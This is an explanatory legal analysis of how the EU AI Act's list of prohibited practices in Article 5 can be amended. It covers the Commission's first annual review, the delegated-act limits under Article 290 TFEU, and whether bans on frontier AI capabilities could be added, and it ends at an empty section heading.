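# How the EU AI Act's list of prohibited practices can be amended, and whether it could take in bans on frontier AI capabilities

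## What Article 5 prohibits and where it stands in the AI Act

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024. As a regulation, it binds companies and public bodies in every member state directly, without national parliaments having to turn it into national law. Article 5 lists the practices the Act prohibits, either entirely or with narrow exceptions. The list began with eight entries. EU lawmakers extended it for the first time in July 2026, and the European Commission must assess every year whether it needs changing again.

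Three institutions make EU law. The European Commission, the EU's executive, drafts new laws and oversees how existing ones work. Voters in each EU country elect the members of the European Parliament. The Council of the European Union ("the Council") represents the governments of the member states. The Commission published a draft of the AI Act in April 2021, but the institutions disagreed about matters ranging from the law's scope to its enforcement and reached a compromise only in December 2023, as the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha (2025) recounts in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*.

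### Risk tiers for systems, a separate chapter for models

Smuha describes the Act as essentially product safety legislation. Much like EU law on toys or medical devices, it requires AI systems to meet common European rules before they can be sold, and the rules get stricter as the risk rises. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices established by Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2025) set out four tiers of risk.

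The top tier, unacceptable risk, covers the practices that Article 5 prohibits. High-risk systems, the second tier, are legal, but their providers must manage risks, control the quality of their data, keep technical records and arrange for human oversight. Some of these systems are parts of products that already need safety approval, such as cars. Others appear in Annex III, a list of sensitive uses that includes software for hiring people or detecting cheating in exams. The third tier carries only transparency duties, such as ensuring that a chatbot's users can know they are talking to a machine. Everything else counts as minimal risk, and the Act adds no new requirements for it.

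Most systems that escape a prohibition through one of its exceptions fall into the high-risk tier. Article 5 prohibits emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, for example, but elsewhere it is classed as high-risk and can be lawful.

General-purpose AI models fall outside this pyramid, in Chapter V of the Act. The Commission's 2021 draft had no such chapter. Smuha attributes its addition to the rapid spread of generative AI, especially after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing from its research service, explains that the Act regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities. All providers of these models must comply with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. They must also keep technical documentation, though the Act exempts most models released under a free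 and open-source licence from that duty. Extra duties apply to models with systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models. People often call those frontier models, though the Act does not use the term.

The Act's rules that depend on what a model can do are duties set out in Chapter V, while its prohibitions are in Chapter II and concern AI systems. The opening article also lists "prohibitions of certain AI practices" separately from rules for marketing general-purpose models, in the consolidated text that the law firm Osborne Clarke published as *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

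### The terms on which the prohibitions turn

*Article 3* of the Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some degree of autonomy and infers from its input how to produce results, which may be forecasts, text, images, advice or decisions. It defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently do a wide range of tasks and that developers can build into many systems.

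OpenAI's GPT models and Google's Gemini are general-purpose models. A model becomes part of an AI system once someone adds further components, such as a user interface. The European Commission applies this reasoning to AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own. In its view, an agent typically contains a general-purpose model and is itself an AI system because it usually has some form of interface. A general-purpose AI system is one that is built on a general-purpose model and can itself serve many purposes, such as a general chatbot.

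Two kinds of actor matter for Article 5. A provider develops a system or model, or has someone else develop it, and markets it under its own name, for money or free of charge. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity. If a company buys software to screen job applicants, the software firm is the provider and the company is the deployer. The employee who runs the software is neither. An organisation that builds a tool and uses it is both. The Act also covers providers outside the Union if they market their systems inside it.

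Three events can trigger a prohibition.

- Placing on the market means making a system or model available in the EU for the first time, in the course of a commercial activity. Online access counts, and so does a free download.
- Putting into service means supplying a system for its first use, to a deployer or for the supplier's own use, for its intended purpose. The Commission's guidelines give the example of a public authority that builds its own scoring system to predict benefit fraud and starts running it. Nothing has gone on sale, but the authority has put the system into service.
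- Use has no definition in the Act. The Commission reads it broadly, as any deployment of the system after either of the other two events, including building it into a larger process.

"Placing on the market" covers both AI systems and models, while "putting into service" covers only systems. "Putting into service" depends on the system's intended purpose, which is the use the provider has in mind, as described in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. "Use" is wider, since the Commission reads it to include misuse, even misuse the provider could not have foreseen. For example, an employer who uses a tool to infer workers' emotions breaks the law even if the tool's contract forbids this.

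### The eight original prohibitions

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit organisation that runs a reference site on the Act, reproduces the original wording of Article 5. In plain language, its eight points cover:

- (a) systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in a way likely to cause significant harm;
- (b) systems that distort behaviour in a similarly harmful way by exploiting someone's age, disability, or social or economic situation;
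- (c) social scoring, where a score based on people's behaviour or character leads to unjustified treatment, or to bad treatment in an unrelated part of life;
- (d) predicting whether a person will commit a crime solely from a profile or from personality traits;
- (e) building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting face images from the internet or from security cameras;
- (f) inferring people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons;
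- (g) sorting individuals by their biometric data in order to infer sensitive traits such as race, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation;
- (h) police use of live facial recognition and similar remote identification in public places, with exceptions.

Points (a) to (g) cover placing a system on the market, putting it into service and using it. Point (h) covers only use, so a company may sell a live identification system. The police may still use one to look for missing persons and victims of certain crimes, to avert an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in serious cases. They normally need prior permission from a court or an independent authority, but in an emergency they may start first if they ask within 24 hours.

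The conditions in the other points are demanding too. The Commission counts four in point (a), all of which must be met. Someone must market, put into service or use an AI system; the system must deploy one of the listed techniques; the technique must aim at or result in a material distortion of behaviour, leading people to a decision they would not otherwise have taken; and significant harm must follow or be reasonably likely to follow. A system that flashes images too briefly for viewers to notice uses a subliminal technique, but point (a) prohibits it only if the other three conditions are also met.

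*Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) records that the Commission's proposal covered subliminal manipulation, the exploitation of vulnerable groups, certain kinds of social scoring and certain live biometric identification by the police. During the negotiations, lawmakers added crime prediction, face scraping, emotion recognition and biometric categorisation, which make up half of the list as first adopted.

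*Recital 28*, on the European Commission's website, gives the reason for the prohibitions. Recitals are numbered paragraphs in the preamble of an EU law that explain its provisions. This recital says that people can misuse AI for "manipulative, exploitative and social control practices", and that these practices contradict EU values, including human dignity, democracy and the rule of law. It also cites rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, including privacy, data protection and the rights of the child.

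This rationale concerns what people do to other people with AI. It does not mention accidents, weapons or loss of control over a system. The Commission sometimes describes the top tier more broadly. Its overview page, *AI Act*, refers to systems that are a clear threat to people's "safety, livelihoods and rights". The Act as a whole also aims to protect health and safety as well as fundamental rights. A prohibition aimed at physical danger would therefore be compatible with the Act, but its drafters would have to supply reasons that recital 28 does not contain.

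### Fines, enforcement and dates

A breach of Article 5 carries the highest fine in the Act. Article 99, reproduced in its current form in the Future of Life Institute's *Chapter XII*, sets the maximum at EUR 35 million or, for a company, 7% of its worldwide turnover in the previous year, whichever is higher. The percentage is higher once turnover passes EUR 500 million. For small and medium-sized businesses, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts. *Article 101*, on the European Commission's website, sets a lower maximum of 3% of turnover or EUR 15 million, whichever is higher, for providers of general-purpose models that break the rules in Chapter V.

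National market surveillance authorities, which also check the safety of other products, enforce the prohibitions, while the Commission supervises general-purpose models through its AI Office. Anyone with grounds to suspect a violation of the prohibitions may complain to the national authorities.

In its guidelines, the Commission advises authorities to interpret the prohibitions narrowly because of the size of the fines. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give a final interpretation. Still, the advice makes it unlikely that an authority would interpret one of the eight points as covering a model that is merely capable of something dangerous. Such a ban would probably have to be added to the list.

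The prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025, but the chapter on penalties took effect only on 2 August 2025 (*Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*). The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* dates the start of enforcement, at national and EU level, to 2 August 2026. For the first eighteen months, companies were therefore bound by the prohibitions while the system for enforcing them was incomplete. The same timeline gives 2 December 2026 as the start date for the added prohibition on systems that generate non-consensual sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material.

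### Laws and delegated acts

How hard it is to change a part of the AI Act depends on whether the change requires a new law or a delegated act. For a new law, the Commission makes a proposal, and Parliament and Council must both agree to the same text. A delegated act is a measure that the Commission adopts by itself to supplement a law or change its non-essential parts. The Commission can do this only where the law gives it that power, and the act takes effect only if neither Parliament nor Council objects. Delegated acts allow technical details that go out of date to be updated quickly, without lawmakers having to reopen the whole law each time.

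A small example is the Commission's power to revise Annex XIV under the 2026 amending law, whose text is in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The annex lists codes for types of AI system, which authorities use when they register the bodies that assess such systems. The Commission may add or remove a code, or move a type of system to another category, in light of technical progress.

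The Commission can also amend Annex III, the list of high-risk uses, by delegated act, but it cannot amend Article 5 that way. It can make another use of AI high-risk on its own initiative, subject to objection, but needs the agreement of both Parliament and Council to prohibit one. Lawmakers did extend Article 5 in 2026 by passing a new law, so Smuha's statement that the annexes on high-risk systems can be updated over time "unlike the list of prohibited practices" is too strong if taken literally.

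A ban on a frontier capability would also need that agreement, and it would have to fit a list whose original entries all describe something people do with an AI system. A model could be capable of helping to design a biological weapon without anyone having used it for that purpose, so it is unclear whether a list of prohibited practices could include a ban on what a model can do.

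## The annual review: what it requires and what the first one found

Article 112 of the Act provides for an annual review of whether the list of prohibited practices in Article 5 needs new entries. The Commission has completed this review once, in a report of 20 May 2026. It found one possible gap in the list, which Parliament and the Council had already agreed to close.

### What the Commission owes

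Most of Article 112's thirteen paragraphs set dates for evaluating parts of the Act. Under paragraph 1, the Commission must assess once a year whether the prohibitions in Article 5 or Annex III need amending, and submit its findings to Parliament and the Council (European Commission, *Article 112*).

Paragraph 2 requires the Commission to evaluate the list of systems with transparency duties, the effectiveness of supervision, and the area headings in Annex III by 2 August 2028 and every four years after that. The headings are the eight broad fields, such as employment or law enforcement, under which the annex groups its high-risk uses. The yearly review of Annex III therefore stays within the existing fields. Article 5 has no headings, so the yearly review of the prohibitions can consider any AI practice.

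The Act does not require a yearly assessment of the rules on general-purpose models in Chapter V. Those rules fall under paragraph 3, which requires a report on the whole Act by 2 August 2029 and every four years after that. Only paragraph 6 mentions these models by name, and it concerns standards for developing them with less energy.

Paragraph 8 requires the member states, their authorities and the European Artificial Intelligence Board (a body of member state representatives) to answer the Commission's requests for information without undue delay. Paragraph 9 requires the Commission to take into account the positions and findings of the Board, Parliament, Council and "other relevant bodies or sources". If Parliament passed a resolution calling for a new prohibition, the Commission would have to consider it in the next review but could still disagree. Neither paragraph obliges the Commission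 to consult companies, researchers or the public.

Paragraph 11 tasks the AI Office with developing an "objective and participative methodology" for the reviews, which must be based on the criteria in the relevant articles. Article 7 sets out criteria for adding a high-risk use to Annex III, but Article 5 has no equivalent for adding a prohibition, so the Commission had to develop its own test.

A finding can lead to a new law through paragraph 10, which says the Commission "shall, if necessary, submit appropriate proposals to amend this Regulation", with particular regard to developments in technology and the effects of AI on health, safety and fundamental rights. "Shall" creates an obligation, but the paragraph lets the Commission judge what is necessary and sets no deadline. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) reads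 the duty more loosely still, undertaking only to "consider the need" for a legislative proposal if the Commission concludes that Article 5 should change. The Commission could therefore find a gap, report it to the other two institutions and take no further action.

The wording of neighbouring paragraphs supports this reading. Paragraph 3 requires the Commission to attach a proposal to its general report "where appropriate", and paragraph 13 uses the same wording for a report on enforcement due in 2031. Paragraph 1 does not mention a proposal. Unlike paragraph 3, it also does not require the Commission to publish its findings, although the Commission published its first report and has promised to publish the next.

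### When the duty ends

Paragraph 1 requires the yearly assessment only "until the end of the period of the delegation of power" under Article 97. That article governs the Commission's power to adopt delegated acts, including those that change Annex III. The Commission cannot change the prohibitions in Article 5 by delegated act, yet the requirement to review them every year lasts only as long as the delegation does.

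*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, set the current wording of Article 97. The main delegation runs for five years from 1 August 2024, so its first period ends in the summer of 2029. The Commission must report on how it has used the power at least nine months before then, by about the start of November 2028. The delegation renews automatically for another five years unless Parliament or the Council objects at least three months before the period ends, by about the start of May 2029. Either institution can also revoke the power at any time.

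If neither acts, the delegation continues, and on the most natural reading the yearly review continues with it. A stricter reader could argue that the duty to review ends with the original period, because Article 97 treats each renewal as a new one. That reading seems strained, since the clause is meant to keep the lists up to date, but the text does not settle the point.

The Digital Omnibus complicated matters further by giving the Commission two new delegated powers, with their own five-year period starting on 27 July 2026. One lets the Commission limit certain requirements of the Act where product safety law already gives equivalent protection. The other concerns the codes in Annex XIV. Article 97 now contains two periods, but the amending law left Article 112 unchanged, so it still refers to "the period".

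The difference would matter only if Parliament or Council let the main delegation expire. Suppose one of them objected to its extension in early 2029. The yearly review would end that summer if "the period" means the one that covers Annex III, but would last until at least July 2031 if it means any delegation under Article 97. The first reading fits paragraph 1 better, since that paragraph pairs Article 5 with Annex III, and it was the only reading available when lawmakers wrote the clause. A similar problem would arise if Parliament or Council revoked only the power over Annex III.

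Even then, the Commission could review Article 5 and propose changes, since paragraph 10 has no end date and the four-yearly reports on the whole Act would continue. But Parliament and the Council would no longer be entitled to an answer every year.

### How Article 5 entered the review clause

The Commission's 2021 proposal did not provide for any regular review of the prohibitions. Its Article 84, the forerunner of Article 112, required a yearly assessment of Annex III alone.

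In a set of compromise amendments to the draft dated 21 October 2022, the European Parliament extended the yearly assessment to the prohibitions in Article 5 and to the list of systems with transparency duties. According to that document, the change came from amendments by The Left and the Socialists and Democrats, among others. Those two political groups also supplied the clause on an objective and participative method.

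The Council's position of December 2022, by contrast, kept the review limited to Annex III, reduced it to once every 24 months and had it end when the delegation of power ended.

Parliament adopted its position in June 2023, and EUR-Lex, the EU's online law database, shows the amendments beside the Commission's original text. Amendment 689 added Article 5 to the yearly assessment and required the Commission to send its findings to Parliament and the Council. It also called for an assessment after a recommendation from the AI Office, which Parliament then planned as a separate EU body. Another amendment replaced the open-ended delegation of power in the Commission's text with a five-year one that would renew automatically unless Parliament or the Council objected.

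By late September 2023 the negotiators' officials had gone through the closing articles. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a note preparing the next round of talks, lists Articles 70 to 85 among those ready for confirmation at political level, except for wording that depended on unsettled questions such as the prohibitions themselves. *Article 84*, on a site run by the search software company Algolia, reproduces a later draft with a compromise that combines the yearly assessment of Article 5 Parliament wanted with the end date the Council wanted.

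Lawmakers dropped or moved several of Parliament's additions. They moved the list of systems with transparency duties from the annual review to the four-yearly evaluation. They removed the requirement for the Commission to act on a recommendation from the AI Office, so no other body can trigger a review between the yearly ones. They also cut a duty to consult stakeholders and attach the results to the report, leaving only the word "participative" in the clause on method. The final Act also omits Parliament's instruction that the Commission's periodic reports pay specific attention to "the legal regime governing foundation models", an earlier name for general-purpose models. That instruction would have required the Commission to regularly consider whether the rules for such models were adequate.

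### A late first report

The first annual review was due in August 2025, a year after the Act entered into force, but the Commission postponed it to the autumn. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU AI Act’s first review of bans, high-risk uses expected in fall*, an article for the regulatory news service MLex, that officials were giving priority to the rules on general-purpose models that would apply from that August. Bertuzzi expected the review to point out trends without proposing major changes.

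No report appeared that autumn. In March 2026 the Commission was aiming for April, according to *AI Act’s bans, high-risk use cases first review expected in April* (Bertuzzi, 2026). It had already told the MEP Sergey Lagodinsky its main conclusion in a letter, which said that the existing prohibitions did not cover sexual deepfakes.

The finished report reached the Council on 20 May 2026, more than nine months after the deadline. Article 112 sets no consequence for lateness. The delay made the report less current, because its evidence stops in mid-2025. The Commission asked member states about Article 5 in May 2025, closed its public consultation on 18 July and counted incidents only up to 31 May.

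### The test for a new prohibition

Before weighing any evidence, the Commission had to decide what would justify adding to Article 5. The European Commission acknowledges that the Act contains no criteria for this and that it inferred them from the law's underlying rationale. It settled on "at least two cumulative conditions", both of which a candidate must meet:

- there are new or emerging AI practices that undermine EU values or Charter rights, and the current list does not cover them;
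- a regulatory gap remains despite other EU legislation.

The requirement of harm to values or rights comes from recital 28, which explains why the original practices are on the list. The Commission adds that a practice must be especially harmful and abusive, and that there should be "substantial evidence" that the current list falls short. Danger to health or safety does not appear as a separate ground, although paragraph 10 of Article 112 mentions both. A practice that threatened people's lives could still qualify, but the argument would have to be based on the right to life, which the Charter protects.

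The Commission bases the requirement of a regulatory gap on Article 5(8), which leaves prohibitions in other EU laws intact. It infers that Article 5 should mainly fill gaps in other legislation. This inference is reasonable, but Article 5(8) does not require it. Preserving other prohibitions does not stop lawmakers from adding an overlapping one, and the Commission concedes that other laws approach the same problem from different angles, with different means of enforcement, and may not fully address the risk.

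These two conditions may bind the Commission, though it could revise them in its next report, and they bind no one else. Parliament and the Council can prohibit a practice that meets neither. The conditions still matter in practice because they determine which suggestions the Commission takes further.

### What member states and the public answered

The AI Office gathered evidence by asking the member states, putting questions in a public consultation and searching records of AI incidents.

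At a meeting of the Board's subgroup on prohibitions on 13 May 2025, most of the member states present saw no need to amend Article 5. Nine sent written statements saying the same, and the subgroup's two observers gave similar answers. Their main reason was lack of experience, since the prohibitions had applied for little more than three months, enforcement would not start until August 2026, and there were few real cases to study. The European Commission summarises their general position as a preference for revisiting the list later. The answers are therefore weak evidence that the list was complete.

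One member state suggested that the Commission consider prohibiting AI systems meant for creating or spreading malware that could damage critical infrastructure, breach databases or endanger fundamental rights. Of all the proposals in the report, this comes closest to the dangers that people associate with frontier models. The Commission replied that existing EU law seemed to cover the risks sufficiently. It gave as examples the Cyber Solidarity Act, which organises joint detection of and response to cyberattacks, and a 2013 directive that requires member states to make attacks on information systems a crime. It set the suggestion aside but marked the subject for further monitoring. The report does not identify the member state or explain how either law would apply to the developer of an AI system.

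The public consultation ran from 6 June to 18 July 2025. It mainly covered the high-risk rules but included several questions about amending the two lists. The European Commission received 547 responses, 409 of them on behalf of organisations. These included 150 from companies, 93 from associations, 56 from civil society organisations and 24 from universities, research institutes and think tanks. The other 138 respondents wrote as individuals, many of them independent experts, academics or providers of AI systems.

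Slightly more than 10% of respondents, or roughly 55 to 60, proposed new prohibitions. The Commission reports that a "significant number" considered the current list sufficient, but according to a footnote, that number includes everyone who left the question unanswered. Readers cannot tell how many of the remaining 490 or so had looked at Article 5 and approved of it, and how many had responded only to comment on the high-risk rules. The Commission used the same method for Annex III, where about 20% wanted changes.

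The Commission judged that many of the proposed prohibitions concerned matters the Act already handles through Article 5, the high-risk rules or the transparency duties. It found that others did not meet its threshold, including proposed bans on AI systems used to manage migration, cloned voices in consumer applications and AI-generated personas in political messaging. It considered the current stage of AI development and deployment and the incidents on record, which put proposals about practices that had not yet caused problems at a disadvantage.

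For example, several respondents wanted to extend the prohibition on emotion recognition beyond workplaces and schools to sensitive settings such as migration, where such systems are currently classed as high-risk. The Commission saw no immediate need, citing a lack of empirical evidence that the high-risk rules would fail to protect people. Those rules did not yet apply, so there could be no such evidence yet. The Commission kept the subject on its list for further consideration.

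### The 3,791 incidents

The Commission took its evidence of actual harm mainly from the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, a database run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The monitor uses AI to collect reports from public sources, mostly the press. It recorded 3,791 incidents worldwide between 1 January 2024 and 31 May 2025. The Commission also consulted a catalogue of AI risks at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, mainly to help design its method.

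The European Commission sorted the incidents into six categories. It gives only approximate shares, explaining that the database's short summaries often lack the detail to classify an event precisely. The rough numbers below are based on those shares.

| Group of incidents | Share of the total | Rough number |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the AI Act, or sufficiently covered by other EU law | almost half | just under 1,900 |
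| Concerning products under Annex I, such as medical devices and self-driving vehicles | about 10% | 380 |
| Covered by transparency duties, or hypothetical | not given; the remainder | 400 or slightly more |
| Selected for closer analysis | about 30% | 1,140 |
| Of those selected: examined for Article 5 | two thirds of the 30% | 760 |
| Of those selected: examined for Annex III | one third of the 30% | 380 |

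The figure of 760 includes incidents that seemed to fall under an existing prohibition, such as emotion recognition at work, and others that the Commission thought similar enough to test against its criteria. Some descriptions had too little detail for a conclusion either way. The figure is therefore not a count of violations. The Commission says that a "considerable number" either potentially related to the prohibitions or were similarly abusive practices that the list did not clearly cover, but it gives no figures for these groups.

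The total also does not measure how common each harm is. The monitor depends on press coverage, its entries are incomplete and unverified, and many incidents happened outside Europe. The search can show that a harmful practice exists, but not that it is rare, because harms that journalists overlook or victims do not report mostly go unrecorded.

The Commission excluded hypothetical incidents from closer analysis. It defines these as reports of a risk that had caused no harm when reported, and it limited the later steps to damage that had occurred or had been reasonably likely to occur. This fits poorly with its own criteria, which refer to "new or emerging" practices. It also excludes dangers known only from forecasts or laboratory tests, including many of those linked to frontier models. A member state or a respondent could still raise a future danger directly, but the Commission checked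 the public's suggestions against recorded incidents too.

### One gap and a list of things to watch

The gap concerned AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. Respondents to the consultation had raised degrading deepfakes, and the incident search found the same problem. The European Commission considered whether the prohibitions on manipulation and on exploiting vulnerabilities, points (a) and (b) of Article 5, already applied. It decided that they do not, because both concern systems that distort someone's behaviour, and turning a person's photograph into a nude image does not manipulate that person into doing anything.

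In its conclusion the Commission calls this a "potential regulatory gap" and proposes no legislation. But thirteen days earlier, on 7 May, the European Parliament and the Council had already agreed to prohibit such systems as part of the Digital Omnibus. *The European Commission has published an annual report* (2026), on Portugal's government portal digitalGOV, says the Commission's report refers to that agreement. However, the text the Commission sent to the Council does not mention it, and a footnote describes the Omnibus as still under negotiation.

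The review therefore contributed little to the first addition to Article 5. In the preamble to the amending law, the European Union cites the duty to keep the list under review but not the resulting report. The Commission's legal analysis may still have helped, because its letter to Lagodinsky, sent during the talks, removed the argument that the existing prohibitions were enough.

It is also unclear how strictly the Commission applies its requirement of a regulatory gap. Criminal law in the EU already covers much of the conduct behind sexual deepfakes and child abuse material, as the European Union acknowledges in the same preamble. The Commission still saw a gap, and its discussion of these systems covers Article 5 but does not work through other EU legislation. Yet it set aside the malware suggestion because criminal and cybersecurity law already existed. The evidence differed, since the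 deepfakes had recorded victims and the malware proposal came from a single government. But the contrast suggests that the requirement is flexible, and that documented harm may count for more than whether other laws already apply.

Four subjects connected with Article 5 remain under observation:

- malware, following the member state's suggestion;
- emotion recognition in sensitive settings such as migration;
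- manipulative interface design ("dark patterns") and addictive design, where the Commission believes that points (a) and (b), together with consumer and platform law, already cover the worst cases;
- scams and financial fraud, which points (a) and (b) may cover if the financial harm is significant. The Commission wants to see how national authorities interpret that threshold.

The European Commission also found no immediate case for changing Annex III, the list of high-risk uses. It plans to monitor chatbots that offer companionship or mental health support, which a member state and members of the public had raised. The most harmful of these might already fall under the prohibitions, and those that count as medical devices must meet separate rules, but most of the others fit none of the listed uses. The Commission also plans to monitor other areas, including debt collection, political disinformation,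 public decisions on firearms and driving licences, and a wider range of systems in critical infrastructure. It judged that cameras that detect traffic offences did not pose enough risk to join the list.

Throughout the report, the Commission attributes its caution to the lack of practical experience. It expects a more substantive evaluation of Article 5 only once the prohibitions have applied for at least a year and common problems have begun to emerge. The prohibitions had applied for more than fifteen months when the Commission published the report, but the evidence in it stopped within six months after they took effect, and no authority had yet enforced them.

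### The second review

The Commission wrote in May that its next assessment was due in 2026 and that it would publish the findings once they were final. As of early December, there was no public sign of a second report or of a consultation for one, though some preparation may be under way privately. The Commission said it intended to coordinate monitoring at national and EU level before that assessment, with the AI Office working alongside the Board and national authorities, and to focus on the subjects it had flagged. It also encouraged the authorities to consider, from their own cases, whether Article 5 deals adequately with malicious applications.

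The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* announced that enforcement began on 2 August 2026, so the main reason for waiting has weakened since the first report. It still partly applies, because a second report completed by the end of the year could draw on at most five months of enforcement, and on only a few weeks of the new prohibition on sexual deepfake and child abuse systems. The wait will be longer for Annex III, because the Digital Omnibus postponed the rules for the high-risk uses in that annex to 2 December 2027. The Commission will owe at least one more yearly assessment before anyone has to comply with those rules.

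## Who may propose a new prohibition and how it becomes law

The European Commission cannot change Article 5 alone, even when an annual review finds a gap in it. The Commission acknowledged in its first review report that the article "may only be modified through a legislative amendment". Such an amendment starts with a proposal from the Commission. The European Parliament and the Council can add a prohibition to any Commission proposal to amend the AI Act, even one that does not concern prohibitions, as they did in 2026.

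### What the Commission can change by delegated act

Article 97 lists every provision of the Act under which the Commission may adopt delegated acts. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 97*, covers provisions in ten articles, and Article 5 is not one of them. Most of these provisions deal with technical matters, such as what a provider's documentation must contain or how an assessment body checks a high-risk system.

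Two of the powers are more significant. One is the power to amend Annex III, within limits set by Article 7. The European Commission explains that a new use must fall within one of the annex's eight areas and pose a risk at least as great as that of the uses already listed. The Commission must consider, among other things, the system's intended purpose, how widely people are likely to use it, what data it processes and how much harm it has caused or could cause. To remove a use, the Commission must show that the use no longer poses a high risk and that removing it would not reduce protection overall.

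The other power concerns frontier models. Under Article 51, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). A model with such capabilities counts as having systemic risk, so its provider has extra duties. The Commission must amend the threshold when technological progress makes it outdated. It can use this power to change which models trigger the extra duties, but not to prohibit a model.

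Unlike a proposal for a new prohibition, a delegated act becomes law if Parliament and the Council do nothing. The Commission consults experts from each member state, adopts the act and notifies both institutions, which then have three months to object. Either can extend that period by another three months, but neither can rewrite the act.

### Why lawmakers probably could not delegate new prohibitions

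Lawmakers could amend Article 97 to cover Article 5, but the EU's treaties limit the powers they may delegate to the Commission. Article 290 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (TFEU; Official Journal of the European Union, 2016), one of the EU's two main founding treaties, allows a law to empower the Commission to supplement or amend only "certain non-essential elements" of that law. Lawmakers must define the objectives, content, scope and duration of the power, and must settle the essential elements themselves. Under the same article, blocking a delegated act requires a majority of all members in Parliament or a qualified majority in the Council.

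The leading case on what counts as essential is C-355/10, which the EU's highest court decided in 2012. It concerned the Schengen Borders Code, the EU law on crossing borders, which allowed "additional measures" on border surveillance. In 2010 the Council used that power to adopt rules for sea patrols coordinated by Frontex, the EU's border agency. The rules let border guards stop, board, search and seize ships, and take the people on board to a country outside the EU. Parliament sued, arguing that only a law could grant such powers.

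The Court of Justice of the EU's *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2012) annulled the patrol rules, holding that lawmakers cannot delegate provisions that require political choices. The Court reasoned that deciding the guards' powers meant weighing conflicting interests, and that the answer could vary greatly with the political choices made. It also found that the powers could interfere with fundamental rights so seriously that lawmakers had to decide on them. The Council and the Commission had argued that it was for lawmakers to determine what is essential, but the Court held that judges can review that question on objective grounds. The case arose under an older procedure for implementing EU laws, but Article 290 contains the same restriction.

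A new entry in Article 5 appears to be an essential element of the Act on both grounds. In the preamble to the Digital Omnibus, the EU accepts that the prohibitions added in 2026 interfere with freedom of expression and the freedom to conduct a business, and explains why protecting victims justifies the interference. The Court reserved that kind of weighing for lawmakers.

A prohibition adopted by delegated act could also be challenged in court for years. In C-355/10, the Council objected that Parliament had passed up its chance to block the patrol rules before they took effect. The Court of Justice of the EU ruled that Parliament could still sue, because political scrutiny does not replace review by a court. A company facing a fine for breaching the prohibition could likewise argue that the prohibition was invalid.

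Still, no court judgment settles whether lawmakers could delegate additions to Article 5. The line between what they can and cannot delegate is vague because most regulation involves weighing interests. Adding a use to Annex III imposes costs on companies, yet lawmakers left that decision to the Commission. They might be able to delegate something narrower than the choice of what to ban. For example, a law could define a prohibition in full and let the Commission update the technical tests for whether a system falls under it.

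### The dual-use export list as a comparison

The Commission can, however, amend another EU list of dangerous items by delegated act. That list, Annex I of the Dual-Use Regulation of 2021, covers goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses, and companies need a licence to export them from the EU. The European Commission amended the annex six times between September 2021 and December 2025, according to its own *The delegation of power to adopt delegated acts conferred on the Commission* (2026). After the invasion of Ukraine, it used a seventh act to stop exporters from relying on general licences for Russia.

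These updates move quickly. The University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025* records that the Commission adopted the 2025 update on 8 September and published it on 14 November, after a two-month period for objections. The Commission announced the next update on 14 September 2026, and it took effect on 20 November, according to *Check your material master*, a guide from the export software company AEB. The 2026 update's additions included equipment for extreme ultraviolet lithography, a technique for making advanced computer chips.

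The Commission can act this fast partly because governments have already made most of the political choices. Under the Dual-Use Regulation, as quoted in a Council of the EU document, changes to the list must conform to commitments that member states have accepted in international export control arrangements or treaties. The 2025 update also included items on which those international forums could not agree unanimously, but EU member states had endorsed these too, according to the University of Liège. An exporter can also still sell a listed item after obtaining a licence, whereas no licence is available for most practices prohibited under Article 5.

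A similar power over Article 5 would be easier to defend if governments had first agreed, in a treaty or an international body, on which AI practices to prohibit. The Commission would then be carrying out their decision.

### Calls for a faster route

While lawmakers were drafting the AI Act, campaigners asked for a quicker way to update Article 5. In a statement reproduced in Statewatch's *EU: Artificial Intelligence Act must put human rights first* (2021), 115 civil society organisations pointed out that the draft let the Commission update the high-risk list in Annex III but included no way to update the prohibitions. They argued that this would make the law less useful as technology changed. They wanted the procedure for adding high-risk uses to apply to Article 5 as well, and criteria for deciding when a risk is unacceptable. Civil society groups called again for regular updates to the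 prohibitions after lawmakers published a draft report on the Act, according to MLex's *More updates to high-risk AI systems, biometrics ban needed, civil society says*.

Lawmakers accepted regular review, but not the faster procedure or the criteria. Apart from the problem with Article 290, the campaigners' request could have made prohibitions easier to lift. Under the final version of Article 7, the Commission can remove uses from Annex III as well as add them. If the same procedure had applied to the prohibitions, the Commission could have lifted one unless Parliament or the Council objected in time. Lawmakers could have avoided this by allowing only additions.

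There was also some tension within the statement. The organisations criticised the draft, in a passage on technical standards, for leaving political decisions to private standard-setting bodies, and asked that decisions on fundamental rights stay under the democratic scrutiny of EU lawmakers. Delegated acts receive much more scrutiny than private standards, since Parliament can block them, but the same principle counts against letting the Commission decide what to ban.

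### Who can propose, ask and advise

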